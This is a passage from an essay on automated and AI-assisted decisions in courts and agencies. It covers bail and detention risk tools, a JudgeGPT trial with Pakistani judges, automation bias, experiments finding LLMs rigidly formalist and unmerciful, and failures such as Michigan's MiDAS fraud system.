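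Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, similarly concluded that officers in New York began departing from the tool's advice in February 2017, a few weeks after Trump took office, and that a software change four months later made their practice official. ICE had already adjusted the tool's scoring in December 2013 to accommodate supervisors who kept disagreeing with it.

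Many ICE officers already wanted to detain people, or believed that their superiors wanted it, and the new version of the software no longer advised against it. Because the officers answer to the people who set the tool, they are a poor check on policy from above. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city, who do not answer to whoever sets their tool, often released defendants whom it recommended jailing.

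The case also raises doubts about Green's remedy. Public review would have made ICE defend a risk tool that could no longer recommend releasing anyone, however low the risk. But the president had announced the policy openly, and an administration that wanted more detention might well have approved the change. Review might have made more difference in February 2015, under the previous president, when the tool stopped recommending bond. The New York office offered bond in 559 cases in 2014, 45 in 2015 and one in 2016. Enforcement priorities changed around the same time, which probably explains some of the fall but hardly the near disappearance of bond.

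### Why judges follow advice they did not need

A recommendation can also push overseers towards leniency. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 bail decisions in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013. A court employee described each case to the judge by telephone and could mention whether a points-based tool rated the defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. From June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

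The law did not change how the tool calculated risk, but decisions to release without money bail rose by about 50 per cent among low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges already knew the risk ratings, so a recommendation based on them should have made no difference if judges used the tool only for information.

Part of that rise may have come from judges who had ignored the ratings until the law made them part of every call. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the ratings in about 80 per cent of cases, and adjusted for the rest. For defendants close to the line between moderate and high risk, the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with minor charges and no risk factors, whom judges could recognise as low-risk without a tool.

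Her explanation is that the recommendation made a mistake less costly for the judge. A judge takes the blame for a mistaken release, while a mistaken jailing goes unnoticed. In a simplified version of Albright's model, the judge sets money bail when

chance that bail keeps him in jail × cost to her of jailing him < chance of trouble if released × blame for releasing him

Suppose that setting bail has a 50 per cent chance of keeping a defendant in jail, which would bring the judge 2 points of criticism. If she releases him, there is a 15 per cent chance that he gets into trouble, which would bring her 10 points. Her expected criticism is 1.0 point for setting bail and 1.5 for releasing him, so she sets bail. Once the legislature recommends release, she can say that she followed the law, and the criticism she would face if he got into trouble falls to 5 points. Her expected criticism for releasing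 him drops to 0.75, so she releases him, though she has learned nothing new about him.

Other explanations also fit. A judge may follow a recommendation in a statute because she thinks the legislature has the right to set policy, or because agreeing is slightly easier than giving a reason to disagree. Albright claims only that her results are consistent with the account based on blame. The effect may not last, since judges in Virginia seemed to use their scores less over time.

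Whatever the motive, much depends on where officials set the cut-off. Kentucky recommended leniency for anyone with fewer than 14 points out of 24, which covered 90 per cent of cases, although judges had previously been lenient in only 32 per cent. To match that rate, the state would have had to set the cut-off at about 4. The same risk scores could therefore have supported a much harsher recommendation, and many judges might have followed that too.

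### What judges asked JudgeGPT

An LLM can influence a decision without recommending one, by supplying the judge's reasons. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports an experiment with such a tool, JudgeGPT, involving 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan, about half the country's total. The chatbot is built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, searches about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes, and cites what it finds. The researchers assigned the judges at random to three groups: 1,197 got the chatbot and a course on using it, 180 got the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and 182 got the general course alone.

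Training mattered more than access. Judges who took the specific course sent JudgeGPT about 212 prompts each, while those who took the general course sent about 25. In a typical district, where about a fifth of judges had the chatbot and the specific training, courts resolved 6.3 per cent more cases than the researchers would otherwise have expected. Appeals did not become more common.

That increase is so large that the chatbot is unlikely to explain all of it, though some of the gain may be real. If the other four-fifths of judges worked as before, those with JudgeGPT must have resolved about 30 per cent more cases each (6.3 / 0.2). The average judge decided 115 cases a month before the trial, so each judge with JudgeGPT would have decided about 35 more a month while sending it roughly 23 prompts. The result is also based on district totals for a single year after the first judges got access.

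The chat logs are more useful for assessing oversight. In nearly 60 per cent of prompts, judges asked for information about law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently already reached a conclusion and wanted help writing it up. In another fifth, judges handed over some of the judging by asking JudgeGPT to assess the right decision, supply the reasoning or write an order with little guidance. Judges averaged 212 prompts each, so about 40 per judge were of this last kind. Pakistan's Supreme Court had told judges to verify the chatbot's references and leave decisions to humans.

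The logs do not record what judges did with the answers, so a judge who asked for a draft order might have rewritten every line or signed it unread. The specific course seemed to help, because it moved judges away from open-ended legal questions and towards summarising and editing. A chatbot is more likely to invent something when it answers an open-ended legal question, and the answer takes longer to check.

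The measures of quality were reassuring but indirect. Another AI model compared rulings that each judge had written before and after the trial. It rated the later ruling better in about 59 per cent of pairs for judges with JudgeGPT and the specific course, against 42 per cent for those without the chatbot. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choices about 70 per cent of the time. But a well-written ruling can still be wrong, and it will take years for higher courts to review enough of these cases. The researchers also did not plant errors in the chatbot's answers to see how many the judges would catch, which would have tested oversight directly.

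### Better machines, worse overseers

Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, doubts that judges would keep checking machine-made decisions for long. In a Sydney lecture, he said that if a judge receives 1,000 of them, "economic and time pressures will inevitably lead to judicial approval" (Legal Cheek, *Public likely to accept AI-made decisions in time, says top judge*, 2026).

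Automation bias tends to get worse as the machine gets better. Suppose each decision takes ten minutes to check and 1 in 100 is wrong. A judge who checks 1,000 decisions will spend about 167 hours, or four working weeks, to find at most ten mistakes. If a better model is wrong only once in 1,000 decisions, the same four weeks will yield at most one. Few people can stay alert through weeks of correct answers, and few court managers would pay for that much checking.

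Lord Sales, the deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, also warned in November 2026 that the human in the loop could gradually become a rubber stamp. He worried more that people might eventually lose the ability to tell when an answer is wrong. If machines do the research, analysis and writing, he argued, judges' critical abilities will waste away, and law firms that hand junior work to AI will have no experienced lawyers in ten years.

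In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes away operators' routine practice, but they must still take over when something unusual happens, which is when they need their skills most.

Some early evidence comes from Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied four Polish clinics where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so the later patients may have had fewer growths, or the doctors may have been busier. If the doctors' skills did decline, they did so within months of the AI's introduction.

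Lord Sales wants lawyers to train without AI so that they can supervise it later. *Sales* (Hilborne, 2026) reports that he expects a smaller "expert cadre" of lawyers and judges to do the supervising. Such training may not be enough, because the doctors in the Polish study had years of experience without AI and still seem to have got worse. An overseer may need to keep deciding some cases unaided, as airline pilots still practise flying by hand. In triage, a nurse could choose a category before the software shows its own, which would also keep its answer from influencing hers.

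Lord Sales also said that he might eventually accept automated decisions in low-value civil disputes, especially where both sides agree. He was thinking partly of the large number of claims that people now write with AI. This is consistent with his warning, since a judge who approves a thousand small claims unread adds delay and false assurance. If courts have few people who can properly check a machine's decisions, they should assign those people to cases where a mistake could put someone in prison.

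### Who takes the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. This protects the system and the company behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

In 2018 an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. They also found that Uber's software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian and that the company had done too little to keep its drivers attentive. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

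This appears to contradict Albright, whose judges seem to have escaped blame by following a recommendation. The difference may lie in the overseers' power. A Kentucky judge could point to a law the legislature had passed, while the Uber driver's whole job was to intervene when the software failed.

A triage nurse's position is closer to the driver's. Suppose that software puts Dana's mother in Category 4 and asks the nurse to confirm. If the nurse overrides it and the mother turns out to be well, the wasted bed is recorded against the nurse. If she confirms and the mother dies, the hospital can say that a qualified nurse reviewed the case. Confirming is still the safer choice for her on most days, since most patients in Category 4 are fine and nobody asks why she agreed. Her review then gives the hospital someone to blame but adds little protection for patients.

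A hospital could change these incentives by promising not to discipline a nurse who raises a patient's urgency in good faith, and by asking her for reasons whether she confirms or overrides the system's rating. It could also test whether its overseers notice mistakes, as airports do when they insert images of fake weapons into screeners' X-ray scans. A hospital could add invented patients with the wrong urgency category to a nurse's training sessions, and a court could plant draft rulings that cite a nonexistent case. If overseers miss most of the planted mistakes, the organisation should assume that they miss most of the real ones too.

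## Can a machine show mercy, and would people accept it?

If software decides Dana's speeding case, no magistrate can halve her fine, so any reduction depends on how the software treats her reason for speeding. The best-known experiments on this question gave LLMs cases that human judges had already decided. The models were formalists, meaning they applied the stated legal rule regardless of sympathy or circumstance.

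### A war crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, ran the original experiment on human judges. They gave American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. The case was real, with small changes, and depended on one easily understood point of law. The researchers varied whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether legally irrelevant facts made the defendant seem sympathetic. Each judge saw one of the four resulting versions.

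The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the defendant's character. The rate at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45 per cent between the two defendants, but the judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and did not mention what the defendant was like. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared the 31 judges with 91 students from elite law schools and found that the students followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character.

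In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o and found that, like the students, it was strongly affected by precedent but not by sympathy. It followed precedent in more than 90 per cent of cases, compared with 85 per cent for the students, according to a report by Mousicos (2025) on the technology site Tech.co.

Posner and Saran then tried to make the model act more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, explained legal realism (the theory that judges respond to more than legal rules), and told it outright to consider sympathy. None of this worked. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), a summary of the study, reports that the model acknowledged the sympathetic facts and then dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

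### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

The second experiment also reused a test of human judges. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters – Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide whether the law of Kansas or Nebraska should apply to a lawsuit over a car accident. The researchers told some judges that their state had a firm rule for choosing between the two laws, and told others that it had a more flexible standard. They also varied which answer the law favoured and which side deserved sympathy.

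Posner and Saran gave this case to newer models in a second paper, *Silicon Formalism*. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave the legally correct answer every time, although some other models made errors. The judges had given the correct answer 52 per cent of the time.

There were only two possible answers, so tossing a coin would have been right half the time. With 61 judges, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, so the judges may have done somewhat better than a coin, but they did not do well. They followed the firm rule more often than the flexible standard, though that difference could be due to chance.

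The contest was somewhat unfair to the judges. Federal judges usually have clerks to research a technical point like this, and many may not have done such research themselves for years. Posner and Saran also counted any departure from the law as an error, though they acknowledged that a judge applying a flexible standard may be using discretion that the standard allows. Discretion does not explain departures by judges who had a firm rule to follow.

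### Were the judges being merciful?

Posner and Saran argue that the apparent weakness of human judges is a strength, not evidence that the models judge better, because people can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad result. They also reason that a model that decides like a law student is a worse judge than a professional, unless students judge better than professionals do. Posner asked "Would you want law students to be judges?" when he repeated the point in an April 2026 lecture, which the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes.

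Most people would not, but that proves less than Posner wants it to. Experienced judges may be better than students at running a trial or spotting a lying witness, and still be worse at ignoring their feelings about a defendant. Their departures from the law are wise only if they lead to better results. These experiments cannot show whether they do, because the cases were simulated and nobody went to prison or walked free.

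The war crimes experiment does not show that the judges were merciful. It compares a sympathetic defendant with an unsympathetic one, so the judges may have been lenient to the first or harsher on the second. They were also deciding whether a conviction was legally sound, which does not depend on how likeable the defendant is. A judge who wants to be merciful can usually do so openly at sentencing. The judges did not mention the defendant in their written reasons, which suggests that they either did not notice his influence on them or knew he should not have influenced them.

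In the car accident case, Klerman and Spamann found no evidence that sympathy affected the judges, so it doesn't seem to explain why almost half of them reached the wrong answer. In other experiments, however, *Heart Versus Head* (Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, 2015) reported that judges' feelings about the people before them often influence their decisions, even in ways the law does not authorise. When judges don't admit that sympathy influenced them, an outsider can't easily tell mercy from favouritism.

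Open departures from the law may also be rarer than Posner's argument suggests. Norton, a bankruptcy judge, and Rapoport, a law professor, discussed the war crimes study in the American Bankruptcy Institute's journal in 2025. If the law compels a bad result, Norton said, "I will hold my nose and do it". But she tries to soften the result. She warns lawyers early that they may not like her ruling and suggests that they settle. She may announce the decision in court instead of writing an opinion, or add a footnote urging a higher court to reconsider. A model that only picks a winner would do none of this, even if it picked the same winner as Norton.

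### Can a machine's decision be merciful?

Someone who says a machine cannot show mercy might mean that it cannot produce a merciful outcome, that it will not produce one unless somebody designs it to, or that its leniency would not count as mercy because nobody is accountable for it. The evidence is different for each claim.

The claim about outcomes is false. Simple software could apply a rule that halves the speeding fine for anyone driving a patient to hospital in an emergency, and Dana would pay the same fine the magistrate gave her. But Aristotle's objection to general laws still holds, because the rule would not help her if she had been speeding to escape a stranger chasing her car.

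An LLM is less limited because it can read a reason that nobody put on a list. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether models would act on such reasons. They compared three LLMs (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments that produced about 50,000 decisions. In each case, a legal rule conflicted with justice in the particular situation. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice.

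A model can therefore let someone off. Posner and Saran's summary of their first experiment goes too far in suggesting that AI, "by its nature", cannot replicate the human form of judgment. They had the LLM Claude write that summary and then edited it lightly.

Unlike the people in the experiments, the models did not balance law against justice. Suppose ten speeding drivers offer excuses ranging from a dying mother to a film about to start. A magistrate might accept the best three. A model told to apply the law might fine all ten, and one told to do justice might excuse seven, including some whose excuses lawmakers had considered and rejected. A court that wanted the magistrate's result would need something in between. Katz and Zamir found that asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would do, made them somewhat less rigid but still far more rigid than people.

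Predicting what people think may be more promising on other legal questions. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports that three models missed the average human answer by 19.7 to 24.1 percentage points, compared with a calculated 21 to 23 for a typical individual. The models were about as close to the average view as an ordinary person is. But a court that relied on such predictions would get the average opinion about a kind of case, and mercy often depends on a detail that makes one case different from the rest.

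### Formalists by default

The evidence better supports the claim that a machine will not be merciful unless somebody designs it to be. GPT-4o followed the law in the war crimes appeal, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed it every time in the accident case, and the models in Katz and Zamir's experiments followed it when told to. If there was a trend between GPT-4o and GPT-5, it was towards stricter formalism. Later models might behave differently, and a company could train one to be more lenient.

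Posner has a plausible explanation for the default. He argues that models learn from the "official story" of law, the formal reasons that judges publish, and not from whatever actually moved the judges. A model trained on the war crimes judges' 31 written decisions, for example, would learn that precedent matters but not that the defendant's character had made any difference.

The same strictness appears outside the courtroom. Katz's research summary *AI and the Law* describes experiments in which one party to a contract fell into hardship. People sometimes gave up their contractual rights or even shared the other party's losses. GPT-4o almost never shared losses, and it treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally right.

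But these results do not mean that a model would ignore Dana's mother. In the war crimes appeal the sympathetic facts were legally irrelevant, so a model that ignored them was following the law. In sentencing, many legal systems require the court to consider why a person committed the offence, so even a strict formalist would have to consider Dana's reason. The experiments are a better guide to cases where the law does not allow a good excuse to count, and in those cases a human judge is supposed to ignore the excuse too.

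If a court wants a lenient model, someone has to decide how lenient it should be. Each magistrate now decides this alone, which leads to the noise that critics of equity have always complained about. With a model, a ministry or software company could set the level of leniency for a whole country by changing a few lines of instructions. Similar cases would then get more similar decisions, and Katz and Zamir found much less noise in the models' decisions than in people's. But a government that wanted to look tough could also withdraw mercy from everyone at once, much as ICE did when it removed its detention tool's option to recommend release.

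### Who answers for leniency?

Suppose a well-designed model reads Dana's explanation and halves her fine. One might still deny that this is mercy, because a penalty belongs to the public and the model cannot give it up on the public's behalf. On this view, only someone who acts for the public, and whom the public can question or remove, may do so.

Pruss and Allen (2025) argue in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that it is politically illegitimate for judges to ask LLMs for the ordinary meaning of a law, because this cuts off human discretion. The judge is supposed to determine what the law is, and the model replaces that decision with a prediction of what a crowd of people would say, including their biases. A model's mercy would have the same defect, because it would reflect what people have written about similar cases and nobody would have decided to spare Dana.

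This objection is easy to answer when lawmakers foresaw the reason for mercy. If a statute halves the fine for drivers on their way to hospital, the lawmakers who passed it answer for that decision, and voters can remove them. The objection is much stronger when no lawmaker foresaw the reason, because then no legislator or judge chose to accept it as an excuse. Those are also the cases where an LLM would be most useful, because a simple rule can't handle them.

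A judge could take responsibility for the model's decision by adopting it as her own. Avery (2026), in *The "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, recalls that the English judge Colin Birss asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and put the result in his judgment. He could vouch for the summary because he already knew the answer. This wouldn't work for a judge who signs a thousand discounts without reading them.

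Human judges are not always accountable for their leniency either. The war crimes judges did not mention the defendant's character in their decisions, so readers could not have challenged its influence. Posner similarly complains that the reasons an AI gives may not be what drove its decision. But this is easier to check in a model. A court could run Dana's case again with a cinema in place of the hospital. If the fine went back up, the hospital had lowered it. Spamann and Klöhn needed a carefully designed experiment to learn as much about judges, and their results described only the group, not any one judge.

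But people may be able to test a decision and still have nobody to blame for it. Posner wants a human "to flip the coin so we can argue about it", even when a case is so close that chance might as well decide it. Who tossed the coin may not matter to a defendant who goes free, but it matters more to a victim who thinks the defendant should have gone to prison and wants somebody to explain why he did not.

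### Volokh's contest

The law professor Eugene Volokh thinks such worries give too much weight to how a decision is made. In *Chief Justice Robots*, which he drafted in 2019, he argues that we should evaluate judges by their results, whether they are people or programs. He proposes a contest named after John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. A program and perhaps ten average judges would decide the same ten cases and write opinions. A panel of experts would then grade the opinions without knowing who wrote them. If the program did at least as well as the average judge, it would be good enough to replace one.

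The panel would grade the opinions on persuasiveness. Volokh chooses this standard because lawyers often disagree about which answer is correct, and because a program that can write persuasive briefs for both sides would only need to pick the result with the most persuasive argument to act as a judge. He would start with software that drafts opinions for judges, and "promote" it once judges kept adopting its drafts. Businesses could also try it in private arbitration, where both sides agree to it. The American Arbitration Association has since developed an AI platform, according to Posner's lecture.

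Volokh applies the same logic to compassion. He accepts that we may never call a machine wise or compassionate. But if we want compassionate judgments rather than compassionate judges, he argues, the panel can mark the opinions for compassion as well as legal soundness. If the program wins, it gives people more of what they wanted from a compassionate judge.

He has a similar reply to the worry that a machine's stated reasons are not its real ones. People, he says, often don't know why they reached a decision and then come up with an explanation they hope will persuade. The war crimes judges' decisions support this, but they also reveal a weakness in his contest. The judges' opinions discussed precedent and policy, so a panel might well have found them persuasive without being able to see that the outcome depended partly on the defendant's character. To discover that, the panel would have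 to compare decisions on pairs of cases that differ in a single fact. *AI and the Law* proposes testing systems for accuracy, consistency, bias and sensitivity as well as persuasiveness, which would catch more of these problems.

Ten cases are also too few to test for mercy. Suppose that one case in 200 involves a good excuse that no rule foresaw. The chance that a test of ten random cases includes even one is:

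1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 5%

A program that handled ordinary cases well and unusual ones terribly would usually pass. The panel could add unusual cases, but it would have to think of them first, so it would face the same difficulty as the lawmakers.

### Will people accept a machine's decision?

Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, would reject Volokh's contest from the start. Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* reports his June 2026 article for the Daily Telegraph. He thinks AI can help judges work through huge numbers of documents, for example in fraud cases, but cannot empathise with people and "their failings and their follies". He considers a judge's impressions and emotional responses part of the work. He also predicts that people who lose a case will accept the result less readily from a machine than from a human.

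The war crimes experiment should make us cautious about his point on emotion, since the judges' emotional responses may have helped the likeable defendant, hurt the dislikeable one, or both. His prediction about acceptance is easier to test. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments in which members of the public rated the fairness of legal proceedings before a human or AI judge. They rated the human proceedings as fairer, but the gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and when its decision was easier to interpret.

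The researchers also found that people's preference for the human seemed to depend largely on beliefs that a human would be more accurate and would consider the case more thoroughly. If so, the preference could fade as people come to think that machines are accurate, as Sir Geoffrey Vos expects. Lord Sumption, who argues that judging should stay human however good the machines become, could then have less public support.

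Other results fit his view better. *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms* (Yalcin et al., 2023) found that people recognised that an algorithm would be cheaper and faster but still trusted human judges more. Their trust in algorithms was especially low in emotionally complicated cases, which are often the ones where someone asks for mercy.

Both studies asked people to imagine a court case, whereas Lord Sumption's prediction concerns people who have just lost a real one. A man who loses his home because of an algorithm's ruling may be much angrier than someone paid a small sum to read about it. But someone who has waited two years for a hearing might prefer a machine's decision tomorrow. Public acceptance is also a poor guide to whether a court deserves it, because people may trust a biased judge who looks kind.

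### Kind words

Machines do surprisingly well when people rate their replies for empathy. Ayers and colleagues (2023) took 195 medical questions that doctors had answered on an online forum and had ChatGPT answer them too. Health professionals who didn't know which answers were which rated 45 per cent of the chatbot's as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with fewer than 5 per cent of the doctors'. However, the chatbot's answers were about four times as long, and the doctors were volunteers on a website, with little reason to spend time on comforting phrases.

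In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova et al., 2025), people read replies to someone's account of a personal experience. They rated AI replies as more compassionate than those from trained crisis workers, even when they knew which replies came from AI. But none of the raters was the person in distress.

Yin and colleagues (2024) found that recipients felt more heard by replies an AI had written than by human ones, but less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. So people value sympathy partly because they think another person has paid attention to them. A court with an AI judge could not give them that belief without lying about who was deciding.

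These ratings measure how a piece of writing comes across, not whether the writer would give anything up for the reader. A chatbot gives up nothing by writing a kind sentence, but a magistrate who halves a fine gives up money the state could have collected, and may have to defend that choice to a driver who paid in full. The contract experiments suggest that sounding kind and giving something up can be very different, since GPT-4o almost never shared a struggling party's losses. A model could write Dana a letter about her mother's heart attack that she might rate as more compassionate than anything the magistrate said, and still charge her the full fine.

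## What happened where the human was removed?

Software has already decided millions of real cases without a person reviewing each one. The best-documented examples are defibrillators, speed cameras and two government programmes that wrongly told large numbers of people they owed money. Courts have been more cautious. England and Wales have legislated for automatic online convictions for minor offences, and an American arbitration body offers an AI arbitrator whose decisions a human must still approve.

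### Defibrillators

In many cardiac arrests the heart goes into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic quivering that pumps no blood. An electric shock can restore a normal rhythm, but it does not help a heart with no electrical activity, and it can be dangerous to someone whose heart is beating normally. Paramedics and doctors used to decide whether to give a shock by reading the heart's trace on a screen. An automated external defibrillator, the kind on the walls of railway stations, analyses the trace itself through two pads on the patient's chest. If the software finds a rhythm that needs a shock, most models prompt a bystander to press a button to deliver it. The button does not work otherwise, so the bystander can only choose whether to give a shock that the software has advised.

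*Use of Automated External Defibrillators by a U.S. Airline* (Page et al., 2000) compared the device's decisions with heart recordings from 185 people, most of whom had fallen ill on flights. The device advised a shock for all 14 who were in ventricular fibrillation and for none of the other 171. With only 14 cases of fibrillation, the true rate of missed cases could still be almost 20 per cent, but the rate of needless shocks is unlikely to exceed 2 per cent. Rescuers withheld the shock from one of the 14 because the family asked them to, a wish the device could not have detected from the heart rhythm.

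Cummins and colleagues (1987) compared ambulance technicians using automatic defibrillators with technicians who read the heart trace themselves. Survival did not differ significantly, but the automatic device delivered the first shock about a minute sooner. That matters because the chance of survival falls by roughly 7 to 10 per cent for every minute without a shock or chest compressions.

The larger benefit came from giving defibrillators to people who could not read a heart trace. In *Public-Access Defibrillation and Survival after Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2004), researchers randomly assigned shopping centres, apartment blocks and similar places to have volunteers trained either in resuscitation alone or in resuscitation and the use of a defibrillator. With defibrillators, 30 of 128 patients survived to leave hospital, compared with 15 of 107 without.

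Deciding whether a heart rhythm needs a shock suits automation unusually well. The software needs only one signal, which it can measure directly. Cardiologists largely agree on which rhythms need a shock, so engineers can test the software on thousands of labelled recordings before anyone relies on it. There is no time for a second opinion, and without the software, often nobody would make the decision at all. Bystanders still do the part that is hard to automate, which is noticing that someone has collapsed and is not breathing normally. The device would be less safe if people attached it to anyone who felt faint.

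Defibrillators implanted in high-risk patients are fully automated and need no bystander. Their most common mistake is to treat a rhythm that is fast but not dangerous, which can give a painful shock to a patient who is awake. *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality through ICD Programming* (Moss and colleagues, 2012) reports a trial that randomly assigned 1,500 patients to different device settings. Raising the heart rate that triggered treatment to 200 beats a minute cut the risk of a first inappropriate treatment by 79 per cent and the risk of death by 55 per cent, although the second figure is imprecise. The usual settings had triggered treatment too readily. It took a trial to show this because patients who receive a shock may reasonably assume that it saved their lives. Doctors could correct the settings without replacing the device.

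### Speed cameras

A police officer at the roadside chooses which car to stop, what speed to write down and whether to give a warning instead of a ticket. A camera measures the speed of every passing car and photographs those above a set threshold. In many places someone checks the number plate before the ticket goes out, but nobody considers whether the driver deserves it.

*Speed Cameras for the Prevention of Road Traffic Injuries and Deaths* (Wilson and colleagues, 2010) reviewed 35 studies for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health evidence. All 28 studies that counted crashes found fewer once cameras were in place. Near cameras, crashes fell by 8 to 49 per cent, and crashes that killed or seriously injured someone fell by 11 to 44 per cent.

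None of the studies was a randomised trial, and councils tend to put cameras where there have just been several crashes. Suppose 100 bends each average four crashes a year, and five of them happen to have eight in one year. If the council puts cameras on those five, crashes there will probably fall by about half the next year even if the cameras have no effect. Some studies allowed for this better than others, so the direction of the cameras' effect is more certain than its size.

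Florida's officers recorded reduced speeds for white drivers more often than for others, a leniency that cameras cannot show. The best evidence on racial gaps without that discretion comes from Chicago. *The Racial Composition of Road Users, Traffic Citations, and Police Stops* (Xu et al., 2024) uses location data from mobile phones to estimate who was driving on each street. Speed camera tickets matched the mix of drivers much more closely than police stops did. Where half the drivers were Black, Black drivers received about 54 per cent of camera tickets but made up about 70 per cent of police stops. However, the study had to infer race from the neighbourhoods where people lived, and police stop people for many reasons besides speed.

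Cameras treated drivers on the same street equally, but fines still differed across the city. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in 2022 that households in mostly Black and mostly Hispanic postal districts had received camera tickets at about twice the rate of those in mostly white ones. These findings can both be true because officials choose where to put the cameras, and wide, fast roads encourage drivers of any race to speed. If more of those roads run through Black neighbourhoods, the people who live there will get more tickets.

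The fines are also harder on people with less money. A $100 ticket is 0.5 per cent of a year's income for someone who earns $20,000 and 0.05 per cent for someone who earns $200,000. In Chicago the fine doubled if the driver did not pay in time, which penalised people who were short of cash. An officer might have let a poor driver off, though there is little evidence that officers spare people for this reason. Finland ties fines for serious speeding to income, which a camera system could do just as easily.

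Speed cameras sometimes give false readings. In 2012 the Baltimore Sun reported that a camera had fined a driver for doing 38 mph while his car was stopped at a red light. A police officer was supposed to approve every ticket, yet this one had gone out. Baltimore's errors came to light because each ticket carried evidence that the driver could check, in this case the city's own images showing that the car had not moved. An audit later put the error rate above 10 per cent, and the city shut the cameras down.

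### Michigan's fraud findings

The two worst failures happened in benefit agencies rather than courts, but their software, unlike a defibrillator, had to reach conclusions about law and fault. In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. Until then, its staff had made these findings. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), consultants advised the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought it too punitive. The consultants also advised that an examiner should review each of the computer's recommendations and get a manager's approval before disagreeing with one. The agency did not make that review a general requirement.

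MiDAS compared what employers said they had paid with what claimants had reported. When the two did not match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire and allowed 10 days for a reply online or 14 by post. If no reply came, it recorded deliberate fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of fraud, even if the claimant had indicated that she had not meant to mislead anyone. The software could not judge intent. After a finding of fraud, it demanded repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the sum. If the claimant did not pay, it took her tax refunds, and the agency could take part of her wages.

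Kristen Mendyk, one of the people who sued, had moved, and the questionnaires went to her old address. The agency collected almost $6,000 from her. She admitted reporting the wrong wages but said it was an honest mistake. MiDAS could not distinguish honest mistakes from fraud.

After the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency ended automatic fraud findings in August 2015, it reviewed the cases in which people had not appealed. The agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results.

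| Who made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Press reports usually give a higher figure for the software, 93 per cent, from an earlier, partial review covered by Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). That review had reversed 20,965 of 22,427 findings, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*. The 85 per cent figure is better because it comes from the final, complete review.

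Most of the people whose findings the agency reversed had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended fraud. MiDAS had often detected a real mismatch in the figures but wrongly treated it as fraud. The system also caused some of the mismatches. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records that point to a fault in importing data, which meant that MiDAS often produced accusations from incomplete information.

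The gap between 85 and 44 per cent is an unreliable measure of how many mistakes a person prevents, because nobody assigned cases to investigators at random, and the ones that reached them may have been stronger to begin with. Investigators could also apply the same decision rules as the software, including the rule that silence meant fraud, so they were not an independent check. Even with investigators involved, the 44 per cent error rate was far too high for accusations of fraud.

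An interim review of the cases that staff had handled shows where many of their mistakes came from. In Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency had so far reversed 6,872 of 14,454 findings, or 47.5 per cent. In 72 per cent of those reversals, it had taken a claimant's wages for a three-month period and spread them evenly over the weeks. Someone who lost her job in the second month would appear to have been working and claiming at once. Without these cases, the reversals come to about 13 per cent of all the findings reviewed:

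(28% × 6,872) / 14,454 ≈ 13%

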